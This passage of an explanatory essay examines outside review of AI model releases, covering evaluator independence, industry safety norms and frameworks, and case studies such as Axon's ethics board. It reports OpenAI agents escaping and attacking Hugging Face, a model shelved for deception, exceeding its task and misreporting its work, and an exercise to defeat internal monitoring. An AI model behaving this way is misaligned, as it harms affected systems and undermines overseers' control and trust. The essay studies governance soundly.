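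A common test would suit Heron's board, which needs the same tests from every developer. MLCommons also plans benchmarks for particular languages and regions, which might have revealed Heron's weak refusals without a doctor on the panel to ask about them. But a developer that practises on a test may raise its score without improving its model as much. Anderljung and colleagues note that Volkswagen designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. A single label would hide the trade-off that divided Heron's reviewers. Two of the programme's backers, Google and Microsoft, also sell AI models themselves.

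### Who may edit or block a report

Brundage and colleagues accept that many details about safety are legitimately confidential. Developers therefore ask evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements, whose terms determine how much the public learns.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill to publish such conclusions, especially unfavorable ones. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

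METR drafted the summaries of Claude models, Anthropic could edit the drafts, and METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed.

METR had more freedom in its pilot with four companies. It sent them a draft a week before publication as notice, not for approval, and made minor edits in response. It also offered companies a "silent exit" from the pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that, to keep good relations with the companies, METR seldom contested redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor very relevant. These choices are defensible in a pilot that any company could leave, but a panel reviewing one company's model might find a comparison with that company's rivals the most useful part of the report.

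A developer can redact much of the evidence behind a review even when the conclusions are published. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for a study of how AI speeds up AI research. It could redact anything non-public, whereas the categories it had announced for the embedded team three weeks earlier were narrow. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

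The company did not use these powers to suppress disagreement. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Written agreements bind the evaluator and the company, but much of the evidence comes from employees, who must judge for themselves how much they may say. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

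OpenAI gave its account a week later, after the three researchers had posted a letter about their dismissal. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say what the researchers had shared.

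The researchers give a different account, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July. Korbak says the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers fear that other staff will now hesitate to disagree openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety monitors.

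Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the messages, and both could be partly true. An employee whose job is to brief an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a vague policy more strictly against people who have embarrassed it.

OpenAI and METR continued to cooperate. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week attempt, with an employee of the research organisation Redwood Research, to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. Still, OpenAI employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less than they know. Heron's board could reduce this danger by agreeing with the developer in advance, in writing, which subjects staff may discuss and who settles doubtful cases. The developer would also have to promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

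### Evidence from specialists, judgement from the panel

METR assessed how much Claude Opus 5.5 would speed up AI research. It did not assess whether hospitals, programmers or anyone else should have the model, which is a question for the broader panel.

This division of labour works only if the specialists report their doubts along with their results. A panel that heard only the figure of 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would not know that treating cheating differently gives more than 270 hours. The choice between those figures also depends on which uses of the model worry the panel, because whether the model cheats to reach a goal matters a great deal to a hospital but not to a criminal.

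Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. The science of how people might lose control of AI is young, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. The panel, and as far as possible the public, needs to see the results when competent evaluators could interpret them differently. If the developer insists on secrecy, the panel's technical members could sign a confidentiality agreement, read the unredacted report, and tell the other members whether the hidden parts would change the recommendation.

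Evaluators will often have to report that they ran out of time. Suppose an evaluator has tested Heron's biology skills for two weeks without finding their limit. The evaluator can estimate how much longer it needs, and the panel has to decide whether the clinics should wait.

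## How industry norms shape the recommendations

If an evaluator needs two more weeks to find the limit of Heron's biology skills, somebody on the panel will probably ask what other developers do in this situation. The panel can recommend waiting without seeming unreasonable if most of them would wait, but it will need a much better defence for the same advice if most would publish.

An industry norm is a practice that developers commonly follow and expect of each other, though no law requires it. Reviewers' reliance on such norms leads to an argument that outside review cannot add much:

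1. Reviewers usually have no statute to apply when they judge a release.
2. They therefore compare it with what responsible developers do.
3. Developers largely created those practices themselves.
4. So reviewers will seldom ask for much more than the industry already accepts.

Even unbiased reviewers with independent funding and no ties to any company could recommend roughly what companies already do, because they would have little else to compare a release with.

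### How strong the argument is

Reviewers mostly have no statute to follow. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, but a panel must still decide for itself how to weigh benefits to rural clinics against the risk of a pathogen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of one developer's safety framework, companies' frameworks of this kind also served as a foundation for all three laws.

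The weakest step in the argument is the inference that reviewers with no statute to apply will copy developers. Reviewers can also start from test results or, as two members of Meta's Oversight Board propose, from human rights law. Apollo Research relied on its own tests when it advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. Still, industry norms can influence advice unnoticed. Salesforce credited the experts who reviewed CTRL with drawing on "emerging norms". Heron's imaginary panel recommended a staged release and a date to reconsider, both of which the Partnership on AI had listed as options years earlier.

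Developers created most of the norms because they had the models to release. Outsiders also had some influence. For example, in 2020 the NeurIPS conference began requiring authors, including those at companies, to write about the broader impact of their research.

A good reply to this whole argument is that shared norms make advice acceptable and consistent. The Partnership on AI gives the hypothetical example of a team that withholds its training data because publishing it would be irresponsible, then has its paper rejected by a conference that requires the data. Stem cell journals could follow an international scientific society when they wrote their ethical guidelines, but AI had no such consensus in 2021, which made consistent editorial policies difficult. A developer is also more likely to accept a condition that its competitors already meet. If two panels treated similar models differently,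 developers would soon learn to choose the more favorable one.

This justifies treating industry norms as a minimum, but not as a maximum. A panel could record what other developers do and, separately, what it would recommend from the evidence alone.

### From open publication to graded release

Around 2019, the default in AI research was to publish everything. Early in its project on publication norms, the Partnership on AI thought that publishing as openly as possible was probably the responsible choice in most cases. Openness lets other researchers find errors, reproduce results and study how to prevent harm. The Partnership also worried that a company might call a restrictive policy responsible when its real aim was to protect its intellectual property. Because openness was the norm, anyone who wanted to hold a model back had to explain why, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

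The white paper that the Partnership on AI published in May 2021 came out of two years of consultation, including a workshop at NeurIPS and another with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. It contains six recommendations for three groups:

- Researchers should state in each paper what it contributes, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took. They should also make a habit of discussing consequences with colleagues.
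- Research leaders should review possible harms while a project can still change, and commend people who point them out.
- Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences, and should send high-risk papers to a separate panel of experts from several disciplines.

The separate panel could suggest removing parts of a paper, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. This was a change from 2019. But the Partnership did not define a high-risk paper. It found researchers deeply divided, and some thought consequences were outside their remit. It suggested the field might one day adopt risk levels like those for biology laboratories. It mostly left product launches for later.

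The Partnership on AI addressed model launches in its deployment guidance of October 2023, and says more than 40 institutions took part. Of the 15 people in the working group, eight came from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, five from research institutes and nonprofits, and two from the Partnership's own staff. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, were represented on the steering committee, alongside four developers. Companies supplied just over half of the working group, which supports the claim that developers largely write the norms.

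A developer who uses the guidance picks one of three levels of capability:

- specialised models, such as one that generates music
- advanced models, which include chatbots and scientific models
- frontier models, which go well beyond the current state of the art

The developer also picks a type of release: open access, access through a controlled service, closed development, or a research release. The full set of 22 guidelines applies only to frontier models on a controlled service. Developers of those models should, among other things, give outside evaluators enough access, computing power and time before release, report incidents, and set conditions for retiring the model. The Partnership on AI has no such list for frontier models with open weights and simply advises their developers to begin with staged or restricted access, and to consider openness once they have demonstrated adequate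 safeguards.

That demanded less of Meta, which published its models' weights and had people in both groups, than it appears to, because the guidance lists GPT-4, Claude and Meta's own Llama as advanced models, not frontier ones. The strictest advice applied mainly to models that nobody had released yet, as one would expect from the argument about norms. That advice also becomes less strict over time, because a model well beyond the state of the art one year is ordinary two years later. One criterion, whether a model can act directly in the world, is more stable. Agents now do this routinely, so on a literal reading most leading models of 2026 belong in the frontier class.

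The guidance also sets a lower standard for developers who don't release their models. Commissioning independent experts for red-teaming is a minimum practice for frontier models offered through a controlled service, but optional for closed models. This difference is harder to defend now that an unreleased OpenAI model has broken into Hugging Face.

The Partnership has revised the guidance since 2023 in response to public comments. In July 2024 it added advice on open models, and in November 2024 it published separate checklists for open general-purpose models, restricted frontier models and closed frontier models. In the open checklist, the Partnership spreads responsibility among the companies that train, fine-tune, host or build products on models. A hosting service, for example, could check a model's documentation and evidence of testing before allowing the upload, though this might turn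 the service into a publisher. The Partnership also suggests in the checklist that open models should face a higher bar than closed ones, because developers can do less about them after release. Most entries describe what developers "can" do, so a reviewing body will find plenty of ideas in the checklist but few firm expectations to hold a developer to.

### Safety frameworks as the current benchmark

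By 2026, a panel that wanted a firm expectation about severe harm would look to developers' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. According to GovAI, the company set capability levels with safeguards for each, and promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has separate columns for what the company plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. One row covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to keep filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security against theft of the model weights. It recommends that any leading developer make a strong argument that individuals and small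 teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.

A panel can ask for that argument and judge it. But this framework covers only catastrophic risks, so it doesn't help a panel decide whether weak refusals in three languages are acceptable. Developers also choose which risks their frameworks cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* distinguishes tracked risks from "Research Categories" that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. Fortune (2025) reports that the April 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework* made mandatory disinformation tests voluntary. Disinformation was one of OpenAI's main reasons for withholding GPT-2 in 2019.

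Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026, one of which revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A panel should name the version it is applying, or a developer could meet the standard by rewriting it.

Anthropic expects the best arrangement to be one in which third parties, rather than developers, make the final decision on whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. It suggests that independent bodies could review such cases voluntarily in the meantime. This is close to what Heron's board does.

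### How norms weaken

Norms can weaken when developers argue, as Heron's developer did to the panel, that a release adds little risk if people can already get a similar model. The added risk is the expected harm if the developer releases the model minus the expected harm if it does not. The Partnership on AI encouraged this way of thinking in 2021 when it told researchers to concentrate on the "marginal capability increase" from their work. It wanted to spare readers the same general warnings in every paper, not to excuse publication. It noted that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and that researchers might play down their contribution to avoid discussing the risks.

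The argument is sometimes right. If attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding Heron does more harm to the clinics than to the attackers. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Attackers can also misuse closed models. In tests cited in the same update, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

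Small increases in risk compound over repeated releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last, and reviewers approve each one because 5% is small. After 15 releases, the best open model is more than twice as useful to an attacker as it was at the start, even though no panel approved an increase of that size.

Reviewers can guard against this with a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons compares a model with what people could do in a baseline world, such as one that had only the best AI models of 2023. Other companies' later releases cannot make a model look harmless by that measure. Reviewers still need the ordinary comparison to judge what a delay would achieve today. If Heron is far above the 2023 baseline but barely better than its downloadable rivals, it is dangerous, but holding it back will do little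 to reduce the danger.

Norms can also weaken through clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model without them. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, after the Hugging Face attack and signs that another model might have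 reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an image Nossel uses to recommend the opposite. Under the February terms, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its competitors had robust protections. If competitors went ahead with weaker protections, it would "not necessarily delay".

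The July version keeps a set of commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic commits to following its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same, but says it cannot promise to follow them alone. It reasons that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine the pace of development. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

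The reasoning is respectable, but it has an unfortunate result if everyone adopts it. Two developers might each be willing to keep strict safeguards if the other does, but both may relax them if neither can see what the other is doing. A reviewing body with contracts with both companies could help by telling each whether the other was keeping to the rules.

Tech Newsday concludes that no major laboratory now has a binding public commitment to stop if its safety measures fall behind its models. A panel that recommends a pause can therefore no longer point to a leading company that has promised one.

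### How norms become stricter

Published comparisons put pressure on developers whose practices are worse than their competitors'. Wan and colleagues score developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and most revealed things they had not published before. In 2025 it fell to about 40. Changes in the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

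Five of the largest developers ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which suggests that comparisons work best when customers read them. This fits the interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which indicate that developers often neglect disclosures unless they help sell a product or satisfy a regulator.

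The Partnership on AI now publishes its own comparisons. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models after release, and found uneven progress. Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) notes that more is known than ever about how people use the models, but not about how often harms and serious incidents occur. A panel could use these findings to press Heron's developer for usage figures, but could not tell whether the developer's record of harm was better or worse than average.

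A practice becomes much harder to abandon once legislators write it into law, because a developer cannot drop a legal duty when a rival behaves badly. Safety frameworks are one example. Wan and colleagues report that their 2023 index also fed into the transparency rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic deals with its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so rewriting its voluntary policy does not change those duties. But legislators who copy a practice tend to copy its gaps. If developers test refusals only in English, a law modelled on what they do is unlikely to require testing in Swahili.

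### Heron in 2019, 2023 and 2026

Suppose reviewers had the same evidence about Heron in each of these years. It is noticeably better than the best downloadable model, two days of fine-tuning remove its refusals, and clinics would benefit from it. (No model in 2019 could do what Heron does, so its abilities have to be relative to its time.)

In 2019, reviewers would have treated open publication as the default, and the developer's opponents would have had to argue for delay. OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 would have been one precedent for releasing a smaller version first. The reviewers would probably have advised publishing the weights with a frank discussion of misuse and a code of conduct. A report from an outside evaluator would have been unusual.

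In 2023 the recommendation would depend largely on Heron's category. The reviewers would probably recommend publishing an advanced model after thorough testing, including attempts to remove its safeguards, but they would recommend restricted access first for a frontier model. The Partnership on AI advises developers to choose the higher category when a model does not clearly fit one, so a cautious panel could justify hosted access for the time being.

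In 2026 the panel would ask whether the fine-tuned Heron significantly helps people with basic technical training to make a weapon. Of the two conflicting results in the earlier example, the 30% improvement came from students with laboratory training and the 5% from novices. The panel would give the higher figure more weight, because Anthropic's threshold is about people with something like a science degree. If Heron is over the threshold, its developer can hardly argue that publishing the weights is safe, because anyone who downloads them can remove the filters, and protection against theft is useless once the weights are public. The panel would advise keeping them closed. If Heron is under the threshold, the frameworks offer little reason to wait, and the panel might well recommend publication.

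The same evidence could thus lead to publication in 2019, hosted access in 2023, and either in 2026. This strongly supports the view that norms shape advice, though the advice has not simply become more lenient or more strict. The panel could not use the norms of any of the three years to decide how to weigh the doctor's objection that clinics without a reliable connection cannot use a hosted model.

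### A standards board separate from the developers

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that AI developers should not set the standards for their own audits. They argue that nobody would accept a business that set its own accounting standards, and that industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could leave AI companies in that position. They propose a permanent board to set AI audit standards and keep revising them. A fixed standard would soon be out of date. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images.

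Developers would have an active role on the board, because companies that have no say in a standard tend to comply grudgingly or try to deceive the auditors. Auditors, regulators and members of the public, including people harmed by AI systems, would also take part.

Some of the recommendations go well beyond current practice. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture as well as its model, and could survey its staff. They would report a dangerous fault even if the developer fixed it before release, because the fault shows that the company's own checks failed. Confidentiality agreements would be public, so readers would know what the auditors might have had to leave out. Manheim and colleagues also prefer general principles to numerical limits, because a limit gives companies a reason to get as close to it as possible.

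They are less clear about whether the board would decide what is safe enough. They want audits to establish facts and leave requirements to lawmakers, but they also want standard setters to define tests that a model must pass before release. The accounting comparison has a similar ambiguity. Their main example, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for American companies' accounts, while the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standards for auditing listed companies. In Heron's case, a rule that evaluators must test refusals in every language the model supports would be an audit standard. It would give the panel better evidence, but the panel would still judge the refusals by what other developers do unless another rule set how good they had to be.

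Manheim and colleagues leave the board's structure and funding to a coalition of developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies. They do not say how many seats each group should have. If developers had most of them, the board might do little more than write down what the industry already does.

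## What review has changed and what it cannot change

Whichever standard a panel applies, its advice matters only if it changes what the developer does. Heron's imaginary developer agreed to keep the full weights closed for at least six months, which is a large concession. A review might also lead a developer to describe the model more frankly, add a safeguard, give fewer users access or, at the extreme, cancel the release. The evidence that outsiders have caused any of these changes is strongest for the smallest ones.

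Few organisations track what their reviewers achieve. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Eight said that their organisations had an internal board for reviewing algorithms. Three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions, and the interviewees gave no working measure of success for four of the eight. One board in finance counted the absence of public failures as success, but a board could also avoid public failures by luck.

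### Better documentation

A developer can most easily change what it writes about its model, as Salesforce did when it published the Partnership on AI's questions alongside CTRL. The most useful figures on this come from academic publishing. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) studied ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. For 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, it compared the submission with the version the authors later made public.

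| What the authors changed about the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author told the researchers that peer review was "mostly to filter out papers".

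The 17% could be too low, because the sample excludes accepted papers, whose authors may have kept their promises, and projects abandoned because of a flag. It could also be too high, since some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons. Not every flag deserved a response, and in most of the 25 histories only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. The dropped concessions are more worrying for a panel like Heron's. A developer that has received purely advisory comments is in much the same position as an author after rejection, because the reviewers have no approval to grant or withhold.

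### Added safeguards at Stanford

Reviewers may get further if they arrive before the work begins and somebody holds back money until they finish. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review works this way. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, researchers who want a grant from a large AI institute at the university must also write a short statement about their project's risks to society. They have to propose principles for reducing those risks and show how the project will apply them. (The organisers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.)

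The institute first picks the proposals it would like to fund. At least two professors, one from outside the proposal's field, then read each proposal and its statement. The panel can approve a project, ask for changes or recommend against funding. The institute makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the review is over.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One large project would build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked what would stop schools from using the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a tutor designed to keep students enrolled would focus on those easiest to keep. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them on diverse groups of students and consult experts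 on educational equity.

Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff. After the panel sent back the team's statement, the team promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper it published, which is closer to better documentation than to a new safeguard.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects and received answers from 23 projects. Of those who answered, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their research, and the figure was 67% among those whose proposals the panel had sent back. Interviews with 16 researchers produced more modest results:

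- Four named something specific that they had changed. One team, which studied well-being in buildings, made privacy its main research question.
- Six were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to influence their work.
- Five reported no change.
- One might have made a change, but had already collected the data that the panel was concerned about.

All of these are self-reports, and Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers thought or planned beforehand. A few researchers had applied for the grant partly because it came with an ethics review, so they were probably more receptive than most. The people who ran the review also wrote the evaluation, although they had outsiders do the interviews. Promises made to get funding can disappear, as the concessions at ICLR did. The panel planned to check on these promises each year through the researchers' grant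 reports.

The 58% and 17% figures measure different things, so they do not show that early review tied to funding works three times as well. Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers whether a review had influenced them, while Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper. The survey question would probably have produced a figure above 17% at ICLR.

The review has lasted at least five years as a condition of grants, and Waeiss, Huang and colleagues draw on that experience in *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics*. The review panel consisted entirely of professors, and Bernstein and colleagues regard the absence of community members as an obvious limitation. One medical researcher complained that the panel had raised ethical issues without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them, a question that a panel reviewing a model release can hardly avoid.

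### Narrower access and delay

Some of the 76 ICLR teams that made substantial changes restricted access to their data or altered what they released, but Nishi and colleagues do not count these teams separately. OpenAI spread the release of GPT-2 over nine months on its own initiative. Claude Opus 4 is perhaps the closest case to a delay on outside advice, since Apollo Research advised against releasing an early version and Anthropic released a later one. Anthropic might well have kept training the model without that advice.

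### Axon's ethics board

The police equipment company Axon is better evidence that advisers can stop a product or feature, although its board reviewed police products rather than language models. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members also cite Axon's withdrawal of a new tool for collecting social media data as evidence of their influence. They were resigning in protest and had little reason to flatter the company, though they may have wanted to show that their years on the board were worthwhile.

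In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. The police would use a drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted eight to four against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible trial would need, and began to write a public report.

That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and public places, where AI-powered surveillance would activate them. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes the company's announcement that "now is the time to make this technology a reality". The board had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Before the announcement, members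 pleaded with the company to hold back, and nine of them resigned on 6 June.

Axon then paused the project, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The pause came within days of the resignations, after the vote had failed to achieve it. Axon was facing wider public criticism at the time, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed. Axon also gave up little by pausing. In Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Barry Friedman, one of those who left, points out that the company was at least a couple of years away from a working product. (Schuett and colleagues put the board at 11 members and Government Fleet at 13, while the vote implies at least 12.)

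A board can also resign only once. Axon set up a new council later that year to comment on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity. Reilly reports in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that the company went on to buy a maker of military drones.

The board's request on face recognition may have been easier to accept than it looks, because Axon only had to give up a feature it wasn't yet selling. The drones, by contrast, were the chief executive's own response to a national tragedy. The board's record suggests that advice works best when following it means giving up little and nobody senior has publicly committed to the opposite.

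### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of a developer stopping a finished model involved no outside panel. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two internal evaluations, one of staying within its authorised task and one of honestly reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

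OpenAI gave up something valuable when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The decision is therefore good evidence against the view that companies always yield to commercial pressure. However, it came two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, when another visible failure would have been unusually damaging. For customers, it also turned out to be closer to a delay, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

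OpenAI's own tests had led it to add safeguards earlier in the same month. The company announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first of its models to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards at that level, and it released the model with them.

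Outsiders weren't needed to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, and they might have done worse, since an evaluator with ten business days could have missed behaviour that staff noticed over weeks of use. But Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and an outside panel could have published what the standard was and how far below it the model fell. Customers could then have told whether GPT-6.2 Astra had improved or the standard had changed. The panel could also have asked whether GPT-6 Astra, already on sale, was good enough on the same two tests, since doing better than a model that failed is a low standard.

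The public is also more likely to hear about a company's restraint than about its lapses. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its recommendations. If they had overruled their safety staff on GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders might never have learned of the disagreement. One known cancellation is therefore weak evidence of how often internal review fails. The cancellation does mean that a panel deserves credit only for what it adds to a developer's own tests, which in this case would have been mainly an explanation and a public record.

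### Unreviewed rivals

If a panel does obtain a delay, the value of that delay depends on what other developers do in the meantime, so the added-risk argument applies to delays too.

Suppose Heron is ready today, its panel recommends waiting six months before publishing the weights, and a rival will publish an equally capable open model in three months. We can measure exposure as the number of months in the coming year when an attacker can download a model this capable. If Heron's developer publishes today, exposure is 12 months. The table shows the exposure if it waits.

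| What the rival does | When attackers first get such a model | Exposure | Exposure that Heron's delay prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes nothing | Month 6, from Heron | 6 months | 6 months |
| Publishes on schedule, without review | Month 3, from the rival | 9 months | 3 months |
| Publishes one month late after its own review | Month 4, from the rival | 8 months | 4 months |
| Publishes six months late after its own review | Month 6, from Heron | 6 months | 6 months |

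The months of exposure prevented are the smaller of *D* and *T* + *r*, where *D* is Heron's delay (six months), *T* is the time until the rival's planned release (three months) and *r* is the extra delay from the rival's review. A three-month delay for the rival is therefore enough to prevent the full six months of exposure. If the rival's reviewers recommend no delay, *r* is zero and the rival's review does not change exposure.

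If an unreviewed rival model is released halfway through Heron's six-month delay, the last three months prevent no harm. They don't hurt the clinics either, because the clinics can download the rival model, but Heron's developer loses users to it. A sensible panel would recommend a three-month delay, or six months with a promise to reconsider as soon as the rival is released.

The panel will rarely know the rival's schedule. If there is a 60% chance that the rival publishes in month 3 and a 40% chance that it publishes nothing before month 6, the delay prevents 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2 months on average. Heron's developer benefits from describing the rival's release as certain and imminent, so the panel should ask for evidence.

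The calculation also treats every month as equally dangerous and assumes that attackers can use either model equally well. If hospitals and software companies use the first three months to repair weaknesses, those months matter more than a simple count implies. A rival with weaker safeguards could increase the danger by attracting users that Heron turned away, though this matters less for open-weight models, because people can remove their safeguards anyway.

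If two developers each decide that waiting alone achieves little, both will publish immediately, so the best answer to unreviewed rivals is to apply the same rules to them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed on 30 November 2026, proposes shared safety standards that would require developers to show, at each agreed level of capability, that their safeguards were adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a laboratory which holds back alone can fall behind. It paused some of its own training for safety work and says this weakened its competitive position.

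Altman and Brockman would start by checking how well people can monitor a model, but they don't specify the threshold or what counts as passing, and those details would decide real cases. The proposal would also do little about a developer that never joins. In the table, a single such developer with an equally good model cuts the benefit in half.

### Models that stay inside the company

A panel that reviews releases does not review models that the developer never releases. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, summarises the three options that staff are debating: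 keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training more powerful models.

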